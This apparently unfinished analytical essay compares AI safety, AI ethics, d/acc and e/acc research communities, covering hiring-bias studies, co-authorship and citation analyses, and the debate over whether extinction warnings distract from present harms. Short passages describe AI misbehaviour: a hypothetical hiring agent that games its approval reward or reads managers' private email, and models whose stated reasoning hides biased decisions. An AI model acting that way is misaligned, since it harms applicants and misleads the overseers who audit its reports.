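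E/acc has produced no safety agenda comparable to those of AI safety and AI ethics. It has no equivalent of the five research problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and no standard tests for harm. Its supporters expect competition to correct mistakes, so they have little reason to define those mistakes in advance. Buterin objects that spreading powerful technology widely does not help if the technology favors attackers, and that it leaves open the risk of AI taking power from humanity as a whole.

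### How each faction would examine a hiring agent

Each faction would examine the same AI system differently. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to screen job applications. The agent ranks the candidates and invites the highest-ranked ones to interviews. During training, it earned a reward whenever a manager approved its choice.

| Faction | Main question | Method | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
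| AI safety | Does the agent pursue the goal the company intended? | Simulated tasks with chances to cheat, and inspection of the model's internals | Few violations, including in unfamiliar situations |
| AI ethics | Whom does the agent reject, and can they challenge the decision? | Bias audits, documentation and consultation with applicants | Similar results across groups, and appeals that work |
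| d/acc | Can attackers manipulate the agent, and can outsiders check its decisions? | Secure software and verifiable records | Failed attacks, and decisions that outsiders can confirm |
| e/acc | Does the agent make hiring faster and cheaper? | Quick release and open competition | Lower costs and wider use |

A safety researcher might find that the hiring agent favors applicants who resemble the managers because managers readily approve them, which would be reward hacking. But suppose the company tells the agent to reject anyone with a long gap between jobs. If it obeys perfectly, it would pass a test of whether it follows the company's wishes, while turning away many parents and people who have been ill.

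An ethics researcher would be more likely to notice who was losing out, but only if the audit resembled real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found little bias in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' stated reasoning justified biased decisions in neutral terms, so reading it did not reveal the bias. Removing names from résumés may not prevent the bias, because models can infer race from details such as attendance at a historically Black college.

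Auditors cannot assume they know which group a model will favor. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with paired résumés in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* The only model from 2023 favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but the direction of bias reversed in later generations. Gao, Jiang and Yan think changes in alignment training may explain the reversal, though one model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

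A comparison of racial groups or sexes can also miss arbitrary treatment. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write applications and nine models judge them. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 qualified candidates lost their place only because of the model they had used. An audit of selection rates would not detect this if men and women used the same writing tools. It would also miss an agent that treated both groups equally but read managers' private email to learn their preferences.

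A d/acc supporter might want a record that applicants and auditors can check. *Pramana*, which has no stated link to d/acc, describes a system that records what an agent claimed about each candidate and which source it used, so auditors would no longer have to reconstruct decisions from old logs. But even a perfect record could show that the agent applied an unfair rule, and *Pramana* leaves it to regulators and courts to judge whether such records prevent discrimination.

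Employers see how well the people they hire perform, but they rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done. A screening tool can therefore turn away good candidates for years without losing customers, though an e/acc supporter would expect employers to abandon a bad product. The applicants it harms did not choose it, and some have gone to court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ordered Workday, whose screening software almost all Fortune 500 companies use, to face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

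### Methods that moved between factions

Karvonen and Marks also used an interpretability method to try to remove the bias they had found. They gave a model inputs associated with different races or sexes and compared its average internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages showed how the model represented race or sex. While the model was judging résumés, they moved this part of its activity to the midpoint between the two groups. The difference in interview rates typically fell below 1% and was always below 2.5%.

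The change had little effect on two models' general ability, but a third model lost between 1% and 3.7% on a standard knowledge test. Marks works at Anthropic, and the research applied a technique closely associated with AI safety to a central problem in AI ethics. The research also depended on open models, since an employer that rents access to a closed model cannot edit its internals.

Ethics researchers have adopted safety problems too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the 2016 list, including side effects and the mop in the electrical outlet, within a broader account of how assistants should behave. Documentation has also spread beyond its original purpose. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding security questions to datasheets and finds that only a few are necessary, because the existing questions cover much of what a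 security specialist needs.

Model cards have spread most widely. By 2023, larger corporations especially were using them, according to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023). Leading AI companies now publish much longer versions, often called system cards, when they release a model. These documents report tests for dangerous capabilities and deception, which the original proposal did not cover. A company can use the model card format to report those tests while omitting the comparison of results across groups that Mitchell and colleagues designed it to show.

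## How separate safety and ethics research are

Model cards and interpretability methods have been adopted across AI ethics and AI safety, but these few examples don't show how often researchers in the two fields work together. Two studies have tried to measure the links between the fields, the first by looking at who writes papers together and the second by checking whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both found a wide separation, but neither compared it with the separation between other pairs of fields, so it is hard to tell how unusual it is.

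### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine were large conferences on machine learning or language processing. The other three were the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES and a conference on secure machine learning.

The study used two filters to find papers about safety or ethics. The first was a list of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, taken mostly from surveys of each field. In a test on 225 papers whose subject was already known, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. They also let through many irrelevant papers, so a language model read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and decided whether its main topic was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690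 authors. The model agreed with each of two human annotators on more than 90% of 120 sampled decisions, so the selection is probably sound.

Roytburg and Miller's method of sorting the papers is less reliable. They counted each paper's keywords and calculated what share came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. The safety list includes general terms such as "testing", "validation" and "honesty", so an audit of a hiring program would become mixed if its abstract mentioned testing. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper could match both with a single phrase.

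Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, based on all their papers, then dropped everyone with only one paper. Of the remaining 4,564 people, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed. Just over half of the researchers who had published repeatedly on either subject had used the vocabulary of both, which would be surprising if the fields were isolated.

Loose keywords explain some of this, because 9.5% of the papers were themselves mixed. If every author wrote two papers and stayed in one field, mixed papers alone would make about 18% of authors mixed. If authors instead chose the subject of each paper at random, about 59% would be mixed. The actual figure is closer to 59%, but many authors wrote more than two papers and so had more chances to use both vocabularies.

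The study's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, which means that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined two people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety author and 68.2% for links involving an ethics author. Both are lower than the overall figure because each includes all the links between the two fields but leaves out the links within the other field. The percentages imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. The same-field share is therefore 83 out of 100 overall, 47 out of 64 for safety and 36 out of 53 for ethics. Counting each link once for each of its two authors gives rates of about 85% for safety and 81% for ethics, and the overall figure falls between them.

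This arithmetic works only if everyone belongs to one of two groups. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned mixed authors to whichever field they were closer to, but they do not give the rule. Leaving mixed authors out would not produce these numbers, because no links would then cross between the fields. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have a paper in common.

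### What chance would produce

A homophily of 83.1% is hard to interpret without an estimate of what chance would produce. Researchers get that estimate from a null model, a randomized version of the network. Roytburg and Miller used two and ran each 1,000 times. In one, they kept the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but redrew whom the links led to. They report that homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model, but they don't give the null models' figures. With two groups of about these sizes, random pairing would give roughly 51%.

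Part of the difference between 51% and 83% comes from the method, because the same papers determine both the authors' labels and the links between them. Suppose two people have written one safety paper together and two other papers each, on subjects chosen by coin toss, and each gets the label that fits most of their papers. Each has a three in four chance of being labeled a safety author, so they get the same label 62.5% of the time, even though neither prefers one field to the other. Two people who wrote all their papers together would always get the same label. Shuffling labels among authors removes this effect from the null model but leaves it in the real network. A fairer test would shuffle subjects among papers. Until someone does that, the size of the divide is uncertain.

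Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and measured how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people in the network.

| Share of paths between the fields | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
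| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 5% of authors carried 88.1% of the paths, but they would still have carried 86.4% if authors had been assigned to the two fields at random. Almost any two groups spread across this network would depend on the same people, so the concentration comes mainly from the co-authorship network, and the division between safety and ethics adds very little to it. The abstract of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, including in the version published in July 2026, attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but the result concerns 5% of authors.

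Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections as extremely fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. The share fell to zero in both null models too. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so the removal probably eliminated all of them. The rise in homophily from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed 400 authors is more informative. It suggests that prominent researchers collaborate across the fields more than others do.

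The third test counted the steps between researchers, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the rate was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The ethics network is loosely connected in general, perhaps because its members come from many disciplines.

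The 21.5% benchmark may also be too high. If these rates are for pure authors, their average over all possible pairs is 18.6%, which is what shuffling labels among pure authors alone would produce. The published figure is higher probably because the shuffling also included mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more connections. Measured against 18.6%, the shortfall for safety-ethics pairs is 1.7 percentage points rather than 4.6. Within seven steps, the rate for cross-field pairs no longer differed significantly from the average within the fields.

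The choice of conferences affects all these results. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the papers, or 21%, while the conference on secure machine learning supplied 112. The study also left out preprints and web forums, so it covers academics who work on robustness or explainability better than it covers people who entered AI safety through effective altruism. The second group may be either more or less separate from AI ethics than the first.

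### Connections within AI safety

AI safety's internal collaborations also depend on a small number of people. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of doctoral students in social science analyzed 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the most central quarter of authors, those who most often lay on the shortest paths between others in the network. Most of them had changed sectors in mid-career, for example from a university to a company.

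Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the leading universities, which indicates that their researchers more often write with colleagues at the same company. The type of institution hardly predicted who worked with whom. The students found an assortativity of 0.087, on a scale where 0 means people mix at random and 1 means they collaborate only within their own group. Roytburg and Miller's percentages imply a value of about 0.66 for the division between safety and ethics. The two networks are too different for a precise comparison, and the second value includes the effect of shared papers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a researcher's subject predicts who they work with better than their type of employer does.

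The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and landmark works to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. A canon is likely to be better connected than the whole field, and with about nine authors for every paper, each paper links many people. A reader pointed out that the MATS fellowship program alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that such programs borrow mentors from other institutions. The students replied that fellows might also list their graduate programs as their affiliation. Either practice could make universities look more central than they are. Neither this study nor Roytburg and Miller's includes a comparison with another field yet, but the students plan to add one.

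### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers can learn from people they never write with, so co-authorship alone doesn't show how separate the two fields are. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are all those published at FAccT and AIES since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended the collection from their 2025 review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, with work from 35 research organizations and from individual researchers, including preprints.

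OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored the full text of each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it brought the concerns of both fields together. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and sorting papers by whether each score was high or low produced four categories. The table covers 3,536 papers and leaves out 19 that had no full text online.

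| Category | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% (26 papers) | 0.3% (6 papers) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% (24 papers) | 2.7% (48 papers) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% (21 papers) | 2.1% (38 papers) |

Most papers (95.4%) were disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 32 confronted it, 72 coexisted with it and 59 connected the two fields. An ethics paper was more than four times as likely as a safety paper to be confrontational. One confrontational ethics paper, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and colleagues, 2022), argues that fears of losing control of AI assume that systems work better than they often do. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing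 ethics researchers' work on them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether researchers refused. A paper on bias in hospital data that never mentions AI safety counts as disengaged, whether the researchers reject AI safety or had no reason to bring it up. A paper that cites the other field in passing also counts as disengaged. Among ethics papers, 75% never referred to safety, and among safety papers, 60% never referred to ethics. These shares are much lower than the shares that counted as disengaged.

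The model's instructions also defined integration strictly. A paper that combined a fairness measure with a robustness technique did not count as integrated unless it treated them as the concerns of two fields and connected them. Karvonen and Marks' work on hiring, which used interpretability to reduce discrimination, might therefore have counted as disengaged. The study measures how often researchers discuss the relationship between the fields, so it will miss many who borrow a method from the other field without comment.

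Human and machine raters did not agree closely about the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer categories, and 100 of the disengaged papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their scores when the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are not an independent check, because people who read a fluent justification may accept it too easily.

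The counts for the small categories are the most uncertain. The researchers rated only 100 of the disengaged papers, 3% of the total. If the model wrongly called 1% of papers disengaged, about 34 more belong in the other categories, which is more than the number of confrontational papers. The main result is more certain, because more than 90% of papers would still be disengaged even if the three rarer categories had twice as many.

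### The topics on which the fields meet

The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. About 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers were about moral reasoning or how to learn what people value, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modeling, in which developers train a system on people's preferences, was a topic of 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational papers and 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should adopt. Confrontational papers object to applying safety methods this way, for instance by questioning whether many people's conflicting values can be combined into a single training target.

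The two fields share other topics even when their researchers do not discuss each other's work. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, researchers in both fields want AI systems to be easier to understand. Ethics researchers ask whether a person refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers more often study a model's internal mechanisms to monitor or control it. Both groups also want stronger governance, which in ethics usually means deciding who is liable when a system does harm, and in safety more often means making systems reliable and preventing misuse. Both also warn that many benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, do not measure what their makers claim.

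Some topics are still studied almost entirely by one field. Only the ethics papers covered facial recognition, ways to challenge an automated decision, or methods for involving affected people in design. Hidden triggers that attackers plant in a model, and most techniques for tracing a model's internal computations, appeared only in the safety papers.

Robustness is the most striking gap. Of the disengaged papers, 20% addressed robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones did. At the same rate, about 12 bridging papers would have covered it. The subject is relevant to both fields. For example, a face analysis program that makes most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women may be failing because of distributional shift. Some ethics researchers study such shifts to protect fairness, and some safety researchers study them to protect performance,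 but the two groups seldom address each other.

This separation can cause harm when a solution to one problem makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues (2021), who noted that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had made the models biased against marginalized groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have considered the methods successful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend systematically studying how each field's preferred safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

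Papers that engage with the other field tend to discuss values and governance more than engineering. Between 42% and 50% of papers in the three rarer categories raised discrimination as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% worked on fairness methods, compared with 30% of the disengaged. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, but they fit the pattern for robustness, which suggests that researchers discuss the other field's concerns more readily than they contribute to its technical work.

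### Hostility, indifference or specialization

Published research contains little hostility. Only 0.9% of all papers were confrontational, and the share was 5.5% among ethics papers that mentioned AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a second language model to record the positions that the 163 engaged or integrated papers took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, 71% supported the concern or remedy, 26% supported it with conditions, and 1.4% opposed it. No human independently checked these judgments, but opposition would have to be many times more common than recorded to change this conclusion.

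Papers are a poor place to look for hostility, however, because reviewers discourage personal attacks and the disputes of 2023 took place mostly in open letters, interviews and social media posts, which the study did not cover. Some of the confrontational papers do claim that attention to existential risk takes resources away from present harms. A few widely read critics can also influence how the public sees the two fields, even though members of each field mostly ignore the other.

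Ordinary specialization explains a large part of why safety and ethics researchers rarely cite or write with each other. An engineer who studies how a robot copes with noisy sensors has no obvious reason to discuss discrimination, and someone who interviews the low-paid workers who label training data has little use for research on how a model represents numbers. In most disciplines, researchers mainly cite the work closest to their own and write with people who share their methods.

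Specialization explains the separation less well when both fields study the same problem. About 340 papers on reward modeling did not engage with the other field, compared with 27 that confronted it or built bridges to it. A researcher who trains a model on people's preferences has to decide whose preferences to use, and ethics researchers have written about that question for years. Many of the 340 papers may address narrow technical points, but the other field's work would probably have been useful to more than a few of them, so the lack of engagement looks more like indifference than specialization.

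The evidence therefore suggests that most papers are specialized, that the two fields show little interest in each other's work on some shared problems, and that very few papers express open hostility. Comparisons with other fields could change that judgment. The distance between safety and ethics would look normal if researchers in robustness and interpretability, both parts of AI safety, also rarely wrote together or discussed each other's work, and more like a divide between factions if they often did.

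The gap between the two fields may also be shrinking. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers year by year and found that they grew more alike, mostly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Safety researchers may be taking up social questions, but the growing use of AI writing tools could also make all scientific papers sound more similar.

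### Efforts to join the fields

The largest organized attempt to bring safety and ethics research together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. Its president is the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It held its first conference in Paris on February 6 and 7, 2025, just before an international summit on AI. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, by the University of Toronto research institute SRI, lists Geoffrey Hinton as a keynote speaker and Yoshua Bengio as an attendee. The second conference, held at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

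Much of IASEAI's early prominence, and at least some of its money, came from people known for warning about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, recommended $1.85 million in general support for IASEAI in February 2025 and another $1.95 million in July 2026, according to its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025; 2026). Ethics researchers who objected to the letter may wonder whether IASEAI is a shared organization or whether joining would lend their names to another group's project.

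Some ethics and rights organizations have taken part anyway. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined IASEAI as an affiliate. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human values and social norms at the 2026 conference. The speakers included Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who discussed governance trends, and a representative of the human rights organization WITNESS.

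IASEAI's conference covers both safety and ethics, but its call for papers still tended to put them in separate tracks, according to Roytburg and Miller, whose own study appeared in its proceedings. They recommend joint tracks in which technical and social scientists have to write papers together and reviewers come from both fields. They also want common benchmarks. One might test both whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly, so that developers could not improve one result by worsening the other without anyone noticing.

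Campaigners have found it easier to cooperate than researchers have. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, include the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Organizations can endorse a declaration for different reasons, but co-authors have to agree on what to measure and what counts as evidence.

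Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that the safety and ethics communities need to merge. They think separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would weaken, and they prefer to start with problems that need both kinds of expertise. One is the behavior of many AI systems acting together. Because the systems share components, they could all fail in the same way at once, even if each is safe by itself. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own addressed this problem. Another such problem is public oversight of AI companies. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that bridged the two fields discussed it, but only one of the 21 such ethics papers did, even though accountability is a central subject of AI ethics.

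## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Ethics researchers rarely attack AI safety in their papers, but since 2023 many have argued in public that warnings of extinction are themselves harmful. Their distraction claim is that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources away from harms AI does now. If they are right, AI safety has grown partly by taking both from AI ethics.

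### The claim and its three versions

The most prominent statement of the claim is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two arguments in it. The first is that describing AI as all-powerful spurs countries to race to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that talk of doomsday lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

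Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the language model paper that Google tried to stop, made a similar case with Alex Hanna of DAIR in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of harm include wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, this time against AI companies' warnings about their own products.

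The argument can hold even if no one is lying. Officials and journalists have limited time and take cues from one another about what matters. A chief executive who warns that AI may end humanity makes news, while a person denied a loan by a faulty program usually does not. The executive also gains a reputation for responsibility, and rules that apply only to future systems cost the company nothing today.

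The distraction claim combines three predictions: that warnings make the public less concerned about present harms, that they take money from people who work on those harms, and that they use up lawmakers' time. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Buolamwini was referring to money and lawmakers when she said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute was also referring to lawmakers when she objected that the pause letter distracted from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately.

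### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks only, another read five about immediate harms only, and a third read five about benefits only. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

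The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June on a five-point scale. The warnings' effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
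| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

A positive number means that people who read about extinction became more concerned about immediate harms, contrary to the distraction claim. Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The only result that favors the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce that fall. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so any true fall among its participants was probably small. The two experiments were not identical, though, because half of the May participants were British and everyone in May rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

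The June experiment was partly a replication, but no independent team appears to have repeated the work. Reading five headlines is also brief exposure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a talk and discussion at the Harvard event described earlier raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%, so longer exposure may have effects that headlines do not. And by 2024 everyone in the control group had already lived through a year of such warnings, and the experiments could not remove that earlier exposure.

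Daniel Friedrich found a similar pattern in a four-week project for an AI Safety Fundamentals course in 2023. He asked 82 students about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. Students who worried about one problem tended to worry about the other, though the correlation was only 0.28. Students who answered the safety questions first expressed more support for policies against bias, but the order of the questions had a significant effect on just one of several outcomes, which could easily be chance with so few students.

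Experts' concerns are spread out too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% of them.

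None of this is strong evidence about budgets or laws. A survey respondent can worry about a second problem without worrying less about the first, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar twice and a committee cannot hold two hearings in the same hour. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. If AI is similar, the public could stay just as worried about biased software while newspapers and officials spent less time on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves the question open for institutions.

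### Money

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) points out that the idea that safety money comes at the expense of ethics assumes a fixed pool. Suppose donors spend $100 million on the social effects of AI, $60 million of it on ethics. If the total is fixed and warnings of extinction move $20 million from ethics to safety, ethics is left with $40 million. But if the warnings raise the total to $150 million and ethics gets half, it gains $15 million even though its share has fallen.

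Most philanthropic money for AI safety probably would not otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Coefficient Giving compares causes by how much good an extra dollar would do. If its staff had not been convinced by the case for AI risk, the obvious alternatives would have been its other causes, such as pandemics, global health and farm animals. Tallinn's published priorities are mostly about limiting powerful AI, so he too would probably not have funded research on biased hiring. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, by contrast, came to AI through their work on social justice, and they have little reason to abandon that work because of a forecast of superintelligence.

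Grants from 2023 fit this account. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the best-known warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations decide slowly, so staff may have planned these grants before the warnings, and nobody knows whether the grants would have been larger without them. But American foundations announced large commitments in late 2023 and 2025, which makes a sudden loss of support unlikely.

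Crowding out is more plausible where both fields share a budget. A government agency with a fixed budget for trustworthy AI has to choose between proposals. A company with 50 people working on responsible AI can move 10 of them from bias audits to dangerous-capability tests, and outsiders may not notice. Less public evidence is available about these decisions than about foundation grants, so crowding out within companies and agencies remains possible.

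### Lawmakers' time

The laws and summits since 2023 do not show extinction replacing other subjects, although one important summit came close.

| Law or summit | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement | Developers of the most powerful models had to report safety tests |
| UK AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | One of four roundtables on risk | Three of four roundtables |
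| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans on some practices, and rules for uses such as hiring and credit | Duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| California, 2024 | Governor signed bills on deepfakes | Governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk |
| California, 2025 | New law on companion chatbots | New law on how large developers manage catastrophic risk |

The British summit is the critics' best example. Its organizers said they did not mean to minimize bias or job losses, but thought existing national and international processes could deal with them better. A summit can reasonably focus on risks that cross borders. However, this one also gave the heads of AI companies access to world leaders, which is what the Nature editorial had complained about.

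The EU AI Act is a better test, because its drafting began before the warnings and ended after them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. After the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament published their own letter, in which they doubted the pause letter's more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed rules. The final law kept the proposal's requirements for high-risk uses and added duties for developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. These risks include loss of control and help with making weapons, but also harmful bias.

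In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, after businesses had complained about the burden and technical standards had fallen behind schedule. This was a setback for people worried about present harms, but fear of extinction did not cause it.

Swoboda and colleagues use the American examples to argue that political leaders have not neglected present harms. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the laws they cite are easy to check. Listing the topics that laws cover is still a limited measure, because a bill can mention discrimination without providing staff to enforce it. President Trump also revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little about existential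 risk. Policies can even conflict. Allowing only a few companies to build the most powerful models might make those models easier to supervise, but it would increase the concentration of power that many ethics researchers fear.

Some politicians also say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Soon afterwards, international summits moved away from existential risk. Brookings, a Washington research institute, noted this shift at the 2025 summit in Paris and welcomed it for the time being, because urgent risks needed the limited resources.

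After extinction was removed from the agenda, much of the Paris summit focused on investment and economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. If warnings of extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention instead.

### The opposite complaint

People in AI safety could make the same complaint in reverse, that dealing with biased software and deepfakes takes up time governments need to prepare for a catastrophe. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, expected to find equal numbers of complaints from both sides, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Hinton, for example, has said that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than discrimination, but in the same sentence he said that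 discrimination needs urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of leaving out the second half of that sentence when they quoted Hinton.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives the best reason to worry that catastrophe gets too little attention. Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. Emergency room staff accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. For AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The 5% median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times higher. Even if that estimate is far too high, the risk could still justify serious preparation.

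This is an argument for paying attention to extinction, but it does not show that work on present harms gets in the way. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, but he objected that the vetoed bill could burden companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked dangers from smaller models. Only the last objection resembles a complaint about priorities. Some safety researchers think the two kinds of work help each other, and Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

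How much any distraction would matter depends on the older disagreement over how likely AI is to cause extinction, which surveys of public concern cannot settle. Any time lawmakers spend on a negligible risk is wasted, but a risk of several percent might justify giving other problems somewhat less attention.

### A common opponent

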